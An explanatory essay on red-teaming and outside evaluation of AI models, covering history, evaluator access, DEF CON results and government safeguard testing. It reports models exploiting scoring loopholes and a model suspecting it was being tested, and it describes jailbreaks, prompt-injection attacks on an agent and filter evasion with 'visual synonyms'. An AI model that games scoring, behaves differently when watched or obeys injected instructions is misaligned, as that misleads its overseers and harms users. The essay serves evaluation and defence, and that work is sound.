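# Bringing critics into the engineering of AI systems: red-teaming, adversarial collaboration, participatory design and the evidence on safety

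## Who are the critics, and how can they take part in building an AI system?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly let outsiders take part in the work, including people who doubt that the systems are safe or useful. A company may hire specialists to attack a model before release, run a joint experiment with researchers who expect its claims to fail, ask members of the public how a chatbot should behave or, since autumn 2026, give an independent assessor a desk in its offices. A developer is the company or team that builds and releases a system, and a critic is a person or group that doubts the developer's system, plans or safety claims and does not depend on the developer's success. It is fairly easy to show that critics took part, but much harder to show that their participation made anyone safer.

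### How a large model comes about, and where an outsider can enter

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the program and adjusts the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Engineers save versions, known as checkpoints, along the way. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In post-training, staff shape how the model responds by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding the outputs that human raters or other models prefer, and training it to refuse certain requests. The developer then tests what the model can do and what a determined user can get out of it, has its own employees use it for a period, and releases it to the public,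 usually with further safeguards such as filters and monitoring. In practice the stages overlap, and developers keep changing a model after release.

What outsiders can find depends largely on when they get access. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access. Testing a model without safeguards reveals its raw abilities early enough to inform the first rounds of post-training, but the model is awkward to use and unlike what the public will get. With partial safeguards, testers can try the trained refusals. A nearly finished system is closer to the product, though it may still lack enforcement of usage rules. With the released product, testers see what the public uses, but users may already have met its flaws.

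All four kinds of access require an existing model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think this is too late. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and want critics present at the first, when someone can still ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Prompting a finished model won't raise that question. But developers have a practical reason to prefer bringing critics in late. A tester can demonstrate a fault in a finished model, while someone who objects to a plan can only predict one, and the developer can always reply with a different prediction.

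### Four arrangements, and how much power they carry

Red-teaming means assigning people or programs, called the red team, to make a system fail so that the developer can find and fix its flaws. The team is external if its members are not the developer's employees. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count for each side, which makes it harder for the losing side to dismiss the test afterwards. Participatory design gives the people whom a system will affect a share in decisions about how to build it. For example, nurses might help decide what a hospital's triage software may recommend. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer, with access to staff, internal systems and unreleased models.

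These arrangements differ in how much power they give outsiders. Critics have the least power when the developer consults them but decides alone. Testers have more, because they can produce evidence that is awkward for the developer to ignore. People who design the tests have still more, because they choose what counts as a failure. Those who can block a decision, such as a release, have the most.

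Critics have more influence when they help design tests as well as run them, because the design affects which problems testers are likely to report. A tester asked to look for weapons recipes, for example, is unlikely to report that the model flatters lonely people. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company organising a red-team exercise is predicting how its model will affect the world, and that those predictions shape the choice of testers, the scenarios and the decisions afterwards. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, internal teams generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, and outside testers then narrow or widen them.

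Red-teaming normally stops at testing, while adversarial collaboration by definition includes critics in the design. Participatory design can give critics any level of influence, from consultation to a veto. A citizens' panel is only a consultation if the developer may ignore its advice, however carefully it is run, but it has a veto if its vote binds the developer. Embedded evaluators may see more than any other outsiders and still have no authority to stop anything.

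### Kinds of critic

Some critics think AI systems can do less than their makers claim. Others may accept those claims but object to AI's social effects, such as biased hiring or constant surveillance. A third group worries about catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or people losing control of AI systems. Hired testers may hold no critical view and may even admire the product. Those who need the developer's goodwill for their next contract hardly count as critics in the sense defined above, though the flaws they find are just as real.

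These critics want different tests, and they sometimes work against one another. Many sceptics think talk of catastrophe promotes the industry, while people who fear catastrophe think the sceptics' reassurance is a reason nobody prepares. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour for the language model GPT-4, but looked more to disinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The GPT-4 priorities are close to those of people who fear catastrophe, and the DALL-E 3 priorities are close to those of social critics. So when a company says it has brought in its critics, it is worth asking which ones.

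### From war games to computer security

Institutions appointed people to argue against them long before AI. Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) traces the role to the Devil's Advocate, the Vatican official whose job was to discredit candidates for sainthood. Majumdar and colleagues trace the colour red to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US government, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Later teams challenged the reasoning of their own organisations. Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions after the surprise of the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and the Pentagon formed its own red teams after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

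In computing, the target was usually a machine. Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency with pioneering such teams in the 1980s, but hired attackers were at work earlier. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a US Air Force panel, which reported in October 1972 that "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to get round the security controls of existing computers. The panel thought that patching the holes was difficult, expensive and probably futile. It instead wanted a design in which a small core of software, the security kernel, would check every attempt to reach a program or file.

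The attack on Multics, an operating system that many users shared, and its aftermath are unusually well documented, though mainly by the attackers. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the Air Force proposed a project to improve the system's security, but its manufacturer, Honeywell, declined because it considered Multics secure enough. The Air Force then commissioned an attack to prove the need. The attackers found serious weaknesses and planted a hidden way in, a trap door, in the development system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Honeywell unknowingly shipped the trap door to the Pentagon, and nobody noticed it until about a year after the attackers had published their report in 1974. After the attack, Honeywell delivered security enhancements to every customer, and the improved system passed a government evaluation in 1985. The attackers' main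 recommendation, to restructure the system around a security kernel, was less successful. A joint project began, but in August 1976 the Air Force ordered its own work of this kind to stop.

AI testers took the term "red team" from this tradition but use it more loosely. A red team in computer security tries to break into a particular system, but CSET notes that in AI the term often means a group that prompts a model until it produces something it should not. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming should be a specialised branch of red-teaming in computer security, so that testers also examine the ordinary software around the model.

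### Dreyfus and Agre

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early sceptic of AI. In 1963, while teaching at MIT, he was invited to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), published by RAND, began with Simon's 1957 predictions that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus contrasted these predictions with the record of the chess program written by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, which had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice. More fundamentally, he argued that people sense what matters in a situation without searching through possibilities, and that digital computers could not do this. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) presented a later version of the argument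 as a regress. A program with millions of stored facts needs some way to recognise which facts are relevant now. If it relies on a stored description of typical situations, it needs a further description to recognise which situation it is in, and so on.

Dreyfus was right about Simon's timetable but wrong about the limits of digital computers, which later did both of the things Simon had forecast. At the time, the field hardly engaged with him on either point. Papert (1968) subtitled his MIT memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* "A Budget of Fallacies". Dreyfus's derision did not help. The writer Pamela McCorduck thought it so provoking that "he has estranged anyone he might have enlightened" (quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*).

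That was not quite true in the long run. Terry Winograd, who had written a well-known program that conversed about toy blocks, named his conversations with Dreyfus as an influence on his "complete shift of research direction" from AI to the study of how people and computers interact. Vendelø (2002), in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*, quotes this acknowledgment, but the interview itself points to other causes: the philosophy Winograd read with Fernando Flores, a former member of Chile's government, and the need for concrete projects that graduate students could work on. The roboticist Rodney Brooks conceded that Dreyfus had been right about many issues but denied that Heidegger, the philosopher Dreyfus drew on, had influenced his robots.

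The most instructive case is that of Philip Agre, a doctoral student at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s. By Dreyfus's account, a talk Dreyfus gave there in March 1986 and the discussion afterwards led to Pengi, a program by Agre and David Chapman that played a video game about penguins and blocks of ice. Pengi responded to things on the screen according to the part they played at that moment, such as a block close enough to kick, rather than working out a plan and then executing it. Agre (1997) writes that he had already spent a couple of years recording in detail how he washed dishes or took out the rubbish, and had concluded that people mostly improvise in a familiar world. He went to Dreyfus and to Lucy Suchman, another critic of AI, to find words for what he had noticed. Both accounts may be true, but they differ on whether Dreyfus supplied the idea or mostly the vocabulary for it.

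Agre was attempting what he called a "critical technical practice". Mateas (2003), in *Reflective HCI Workshop*, explains the phrase as technical work that questions its own philosophical and cultural foundations and uses that questioning to find new technical possibilities. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, interprets the practice as resting on Agre's view that AI is a kind of philosophy in mathematical form, with inherited metaphors that its practitioners do not notice. The procedure was roughly to take an assumption that seemed mistaken, work out what trouble it should cause in a working system, look for that trouble, and use it to guide the next design.

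Agre admitted that the results were mixed. His colleagues recognised only one form of criticism, a program that performed better than theirs, and when he produced a program they could redescribe it in the old terms and say it was nothing new. They were partly right, because Pengi still had an overhead view of its world, as conventional programs did. Dreyfus judged the approach a dead end because the programmers had fixed in advance everything that could be relevant. Researchers took up the technique more readily than the criticism. Agre suspected that the paper on Pengi became popular partly because its methods happened to suit a new military interest in autonomous battlefield robots.

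### What a critic changes

Influence of this sort is real but hard to weigh. For safety, a stricter measure has five steps:

1. A critic raises a flaw.
2. The developer accepts that it is a flaw.
3. The developer changes the system.
4. The change withstands new tests.
5. Fewer people come to harm.

A case can stall at any step. Red-teaming alone completes only the first, since CSET notes that it measures security but does not improve it. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the exercise is a performance unless developers track findings, rank them, repair them and check that the repairs cause no new problems. Multics reached the fourth step some eleven years after the attackers' report. In a more recent example from Ahmad and colleagues, red teamers got past the filter against sexual images in OpenAI's DALL-E system with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like forbidden ones.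 OpenAI strengthened the defences before release, which completed the first three steps. The fourth would require fresh attacks on the stronger filter, and the fifth an estimate of what users would otherwise have made and whom it would have hurt.

Even when a flaw passes all five steps, the critic may have contributed little, because the developer's staff might have found it anyway. An invented example shows how much this counterfactual (what would have happened without the critic) can matter. Suppose outside testers report 100 flaws in a model shortly before release. The developer accepts 60 and changes the system to address 45, and 30 of those changes withstand new tests. Suppose also that each flaw, left alone, would harm five different people a month, and that handling the reports keeps staff from fixing four other flaws before release.

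| Flaws | Number | People spared in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Lastingly fixed, but staff would have fixed them before release anyway | 12 | 0 |
| Lastingly fixed, but staff would have fixed them two months after release | 6 | 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 |
| Lastingly fixed, and staff would have missed them all year | 12 | 12 × 12 × 5 = 720 |
| Left unfixed because staff were busy with the reports | 4 | −(4 × 12 × 5) = −240 |
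| Net contribution | | 540 |

A press release could truthfully state that 45 flaws were addressed, but a reader who multiplied 45 by 60 people a year would get 2,700, five times the real figure. The least realistic assumption is that all flaws do equal harm. A single flaw that exposed a million people's medical records would outweigh everything else in the table if it were among the twelve that staff would have missed, and would make the testers' net contribution negative if it were among the four neglected flaws.

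Nobody can directly observe how many of the outside critics' findings a developer would have made without them, but the developer could estimate the number. Its own staff would search the same checkpoint separately and hand over their list of flaws before reading the critics' reports. The overlap between the two would give the estimate. It would probably still understate the critics' contribution, since staff who know that outsiders are about to look may search harder than they otherwise would.

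## How is a red team run, and who finds what?

Whether outside testers find flaws that staff would miss depends on who the testers are, how much of the system they can see and how long they have. The developer usually decides all three. OpenAI has invited external red teams to test its leading models since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues describe how the company runs a campaign, from the first list of risks to the tests that staff can repeat afterwards.

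### The course of a campaign

The organisers begin with threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who or what would cause it. For cybersecurity, they might ask whether the model makes attacks faster, cheaper or possible for people with less expertise. For bias, they might ask how the model would treat applicants if a bank used it to decide on loans. OpenAI chooses its testers based on the answers, and also considers their age, gender, education, location and languages. Testers may be individual specialists, academic groups or firms that sell red-teaming.

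OpenAI then chooses which version of the model the testers get. If they get an early one, later training can make their findings obsolete before release.

The testers receive instructions covering the model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards, the areas of most concern and how to record results. OpenAI often leaves testers free to explore when it is looking for unfamiliar risks, but for a more structured test it may specify the area, the imagined attacker and the form of the report. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. They found that detailed instructions steer testers towards problems the organisers already expect, while vague ones may produce findings with little bearing on how people will use the model.

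The interface also affects what testers find. Testers can send many prompts automatically through a programming interface, while the consumer product shows them what ordinary users would see. OpenAI has also used platforms that display several answers to the same prompt side by side, which makes it easier to notice when a model behaves well only some of the time.

Each tester records the prompt, the output and the type of problem, rates its severity and explains the rating. OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing policy covers the output and, if so, whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. So although outside testers can report anything, OpenAI decides what counts as a flaw.

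Finally, staff turn some of the findings into repeatable tests. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its defences against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs. It then used GPT-4 to check whether the system refused each request or rewrote it acceptably before producing a picture. Such a test is easy to repeat on every new version, but it mostly covers variations on problems already found.

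### Testing models that act as agents

That procedure suits a chatbot, which receives a prompt and returns an answer. Many current models work as agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that agents are harder to test because their performance depends partly on the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed actions. A tester using a poor harness may conclude that a model cannot do something a competent user could easily get it to do.

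The amount of text a model is allowed to process also affects its score. In a test of hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million fragments of text. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the higher limit, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to state which kind of claim they are testing. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, they should use the strongest setup a capable user might build. To compare two models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget constant. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest plausible attacker and state how much money or effort that attacker can put in.

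Evaluators must also check that a score measures what it appears to measure. The model may refuse the task, have seen the answers in training, face a task that nobody could solve, or exploit a loophole in the scoring. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers threw out the successes that came from loopholes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

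A model may also deliberately do badly, or behave well, because it recognises a test. Apollo, another evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 52 per cent of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

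OpenAI is advising the people who evaluate its own models here. Most of the advice would make tests more demanding, which counts in its favour. But the company also asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because many users will rely on Codex too, although it gives OpenAI some influence over the design of the test.

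### How much can testers see?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it. The paper distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to study it, and combines these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

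| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions and read answers and reasoning, also from checkpoints and versions without trained refusals; turn filters on and off | Standing instructions to the model, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 |
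| 2 | Train the model further on their own data; see the probabilities of possible outputs and the filters' responses | How staff ran the internal tests; details of tools and settings | At least 20 |
| 3 | Inspect and change the model's internal activity; examine the filters directly | Full internal reports and transcripts; detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 |

At level 1, called "black-box" access, the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and rare behaviour may not turn up. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>), and would need about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance. At level 2, the evaluator can calculate the probability of that answer from the numbers that the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text.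 This works only for wording that the evaluator has thought of, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways.

Further training at level 2 can also reveal abilities that the model has been trained to refuse to use. At level 3, evaluators can look inside the model for signs that it is hiding an ability or behaving differently when tested. Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access cannot replace another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, may be very hard to find from outside the model, even for someone who has read all the training data.

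Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design to a competitor, and a leaked account of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator opens and on-site reading rooms. They consider level 2 access clearly feasible.

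Practice has often fallen short even of level 1. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, a quarter of the 20 working days that the European code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. As of January 2026, no outsiders had tried level 3 access to the model itself on a closed model, one whose developer keeps the underlying numbers secret. Some government testers had better access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American institutes details of how the companies' safeguards worked and the scores their filters assigned. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so companies may have granted more access than these examples suggest.

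### Experts and paid crowds

Experts tend to get the most time and the best access. Feffer and colleagues found that specialists worked on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 for six or seven months before release, and that developers sometimes gave experts versions without safeguards. Experts are mainly useful for judging the output. Almost anyone can ask a model for a biological experiment, but it takes a biologist to say whether the experiment would work. OpenAI used scientists for this when it tested its o1 models. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more expertise as models improve. They also point out a conflict of interest, because testers who do research or run businesses see a product before their rivals do.

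Paid crowds are cheaper and larger. In 2022 Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack its language models and let them decide what counted as harmful. It published the 38,961 attacks, which other developers could use to test their own models. According to Feffer and colleagues, workers in crowd exercises spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some of Anthropic's workers kept returning to the same kind of problem because it produced harmful outputs quickly. The number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of how many different flaws the workers found, and they may not have tested for problems that take longer to expose.

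### The public at DEF CON

Volunteers red-teamed language models at the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, with support from the White House. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that 2,244 people took part. Each had 50 minutes with a randomly assigned model from one of eight suppliers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Participants sent 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, across 21 kinds of challenge. Not all of them were experienced hackers. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* mentions 220 students from 18 American states.

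The results, as summarised in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, varied greatly by subject:

| Aim of the challenge | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geographical information | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Favouring a minority group over a majority group | 40% |
| Claiming that some people are less valuable than others | 24% |
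| Excusing human rights violations | 20% |

More than half of the submissions that tried to extract hidden information, such as a credit card number, succeeded, but one well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts. The chatbots were more likely to go wrong when a question contained a mistake. One chatbot was asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it is not, and wrote about the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore". Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, concluded that companies and their critics should worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs.

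These percentages do not show how often chatbots make such errors in ordinary use, because participants were trying to cause failures and chose which attempts to submit. The judges assessed 2,702 submissions, fewer than one for every six conversations. The comparison between subjects is more informative, although some challenges may have been easier than others. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that the people who analysed the data came from the non-profit Humane Intelligence and from Google and Cohere, two companies whose models were in the test. They described their analysis as independent.

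Public contests can also attract very skilled people. Gray Swan, a company that worked with the UK institute to run a prize contest for attacks on AI agents, reported that contestants broke every model many times on every behaviour tested. The leading contestants won thousands of dollars each. Such a contest shows what determined specialists can do, while DEF CON came closer to showing what a curious visitor could do in under an hour.

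### People against machines

Earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known attacks or to invent new ones that did not work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much stronger attacker, a model trained against a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when it caused a genuine failure and the defenders when they resisted and finished their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks.

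In OpenAI's comparison with human red-teamers, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and the people in 13 per cent. The comparison was narrow, covering one target model, GPT-5.1, and one kind of attack, prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. Both sides worked in OpenAI's internal copy of an earlier contest, with scenarios the organisers had fixed in advance. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, so it was not repeating memorised solutions.

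OpenAI does not say how many people took part, how long they had or how many attempts either side made. These details matter because a patient attacker will succeed in more scenarios than an equally skilled one who gives up early. Suppose every attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, whoever makes it. An attacker who made seven attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in about 13 per cent of scenarios, and one who made 90 would do so in about 84 per cent. GPT-Red may well be more skilful than the people it competed with, but the published result does not separate skill from persistence. The distinction is not very important for a developer who wants to find weaknesses before release, since being able to make many attempts at little expense is a good reason to automate.

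GPT-Red has also succeeded outside the contest. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. An early version also discovered a class of attack that OpenAI considered new, which suggests that machines can do more than repeat what people have taught them.

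Still, GPT-Red was given a definition of success. People can notice problems that nobody told them to look for. OpenAI's external testers, for example, found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when it spoke. Training that rewarded only prompt injections would not have taught an automated attacker to report this. Ahmad and colleagues suggest using people to find new kinds of problem and programs to produce many examples of each.

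### Does it matter who judges the harm?

A tester's background should matter most where people disagree about what is harmful. Feffer and colleagues distinguish risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, from those that nearly everyone would condemn, such as leaking private data. Of the 104 papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with the disputed risks and 19 only with the widely condemned ones. In much of this research, different testers might therefore have counted different outputs as failures.

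Singapore has tried to widen the group of testers. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 people in nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes in late 2024, in English and regional languages. IMDA, the government agency behind the exercise, held a second multilingual round in 2026. Asking speakers of a language about the stereotypes in it makes sense, but when testers from different countries also use different languages and prompts, a difference in their results could come from any of the three. To isolate the effect of background, the organisers would need people from several countries to rate the same outputs.

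Whether a response is harmful also depends on who the user is. Advice on fasting may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports that how red-teaming practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context and the particular user. A more varied team might think of more such users, but its instructions would still need to allow it to test for them.

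### What the critics of red-teaming say

Feffer and colleagues object that "red-teaming" now refers to activities with little in common. Of the six exercises they studied, some had one round and others had several. Testers looked for a specific danger in some and for anything harmful in others. Actual examples were published from only half of the exercises, no developer disclosed the full cost, and none decided against releasing its model. They conclude that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a display of protection that mainly reassures people. If they are right, a law could require red-teaming without obliging developers to do much.

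Ahmad and colleagues cite this criticism and agree that red-teaming is no panacea. They also want people outside the company to set thresholds for acceptable risk. Feffer and colleagues do see some value in red-teaming, because in every case they examined it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They object to what a developer may conclude when the testers find little. One practitioner interviewed for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) compared the exercise to a rapid Covid test, where a positive result probably means that there is a problem but a negative one is inconclusive.

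Feffer and colleagues propose that organisers answer a list of questions about each exercise, such as which version they tested, what resources the testers had and who will see the results. The second public exercise at DEF CON, in 2024, was a step in this direction. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, one of the winners explains that participants had to find flaws missing from the model's published documentation. The documentation gave them a stated standard to test against, so one bad answer was no longer enough. In *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, CSET welcomed the greater attention to process and rigour.

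Majumdar and colleagues have a different complaint, that red teams examine the model and neglect the system around it. A red team might establish that a hospital's chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose but fail to notice that nurses have stopped checking the doses. Testing has broadened since they wrote. OpenAI's advice on agents covers tools and surrounding software, and the vending machine was a working system with real customers. But these tests still examine technology, and Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to question incentives and management.

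Developers can fairly answer that they do not control every product other companies build with their models. An engineer told Singh and colleagues that the people who know how to reduce harm work on the model, far upstream of those with the power to do it. If so, hospitals and banks need their own red teams and cannot rely on a developer's report instead.

Singh and colleagues wrote for the research institute Data & Society after 26 interviews and visits to three public events. They criticise companies for inviting the public to look for faults in existing systems but rarely to help decide what to build. Many developers would reply that a model is never finished and that public testing helps to shape the next one. The researchers accept that the data are useful, but they compare the public's role to pressing the "report" button on social media, which reduces a person's concern to a label.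 One student who took part in DEF CON worried that companies were "just harvesting data".

Not everyone interviewed wanted a larger role for the public. A specialist in AI risk who helped organise one of the events thought that most people do not care about the details of design and only want protection. Others valued the events mainly as education, because participants saw for themselves how easily a chatbot can go wrong. That could prevent some harm without any change to the model if people then check its answers more carefully, but the interviews cannot show whether they do.

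### The testers' working conditions

Red-teaming can be unpleasant because testers may spend hours thinking like an abuser or reading things most people would avoid. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm and lower productivity, especially among members of marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. They do not estimate how many testers are harmed or how badly. Majumdar and colleagues repeat the warning but cite Ahmad and colleagues for it, so their paper adds no independent evidence.

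*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that researchers should study red-teaming as labour, including who does it and under what conditions, and that the public knows very little about either. Feffer and colleagues found that companies usually published the hourly pay of crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts. Contract testers told Singh and colleagues that they seldom learned what the developer had done with their findings.

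Automation could spare people some of this work, since a program can write most of the attacks and sort the outputs, but someone will still have to read the cases it cannot classify. If developers keep fewer human testers, disturbing material may make up a higher proportion of what each one sees, even if the total falls.

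## Are the flaws that red teams find fixed, and do the fixes last?

Contract testers may seldom hear what became of their findings, but government testers have worked more closely with developers, and some of their findings are publicly documented. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws in the released product. A sophisticated attacker who combined these flaws with an attack on the AI model itself could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time.

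OpenAI fixed the two flaws within one business day. It does not mention CAISI trying again after the repair, so there is no public record of whether the fixes held. CAISI's testers at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They learned otherwise only through further work, so a team with less time might have reported the flaws as harmless.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did test the repairs. From May 2025 until the launch of GPT-5 in August, it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent, and a universal one works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each.

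This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's software, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful text. It does not say how many reports led to each kind of change, or whether any led to none. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks towards the end, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user. OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers, so nobody observed whether a ban would have come in time.

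Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses individually. After one universal jailbreak, it rebuilt the safeguard's architecture to block the whole class of attack. It was still working on a response to another jailbreak when it published this account. Anthropic does not say how long the repairs took or how the rebuilt safeguard performed under a new attack, although the government testers continued to receive newer versions.

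Both governments have endorsed these accounts. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, credited the centre's work with concrete security improvements, and UK AISI called the collaboration successful in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. But both refer readers to the companies for the details, so the companies remain the main source of evidence about their own fixes.

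OpenAI kept a fuller record when it prepared gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. Its staff trained gpt-oss towards dangerous abilities to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve, and asked outside reviewers to criticise the method. The reviewers' advice changed the final procedure. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Getting this advice before release was important because a developer cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

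### Old attacks and new ones

UK AISI kept breaking OpenAI's safeguards in 2026, now mainly those against cyberattacks. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, released in April, that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI was misconfigured, so UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

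A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes several more rounds of testing. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

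OpenAI says in the same document that it dealt with every finding from four private red teams, which had tested the safeguards for more than a month. This is consistent with UK AISI's results, because a skilled attacker can still invent a new attack after a developer has blocked every one on its list.

OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, had a similar outcome. The strongest universal jailbreak it found got the model to complete 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, compared with 83 per cent when OpenAI switched off the blocking. After further changes, the same attack got it to complete none, but UK AISI was finding other attacks.

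Ordinary software flaws are easier to fix permanently than jailbreaks. If a program fails to check a password, a programmer can add the check and confirm that it works. A jailbreak exploits errors in how a model or filter separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and those requests can be worded in endless ways. Training a filter on one jailbreak may help it detect close variants but not distant ones. The developer can make the filter stricter, but it will then also block more harmless work. OpenAI estimates that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It admits that they also hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

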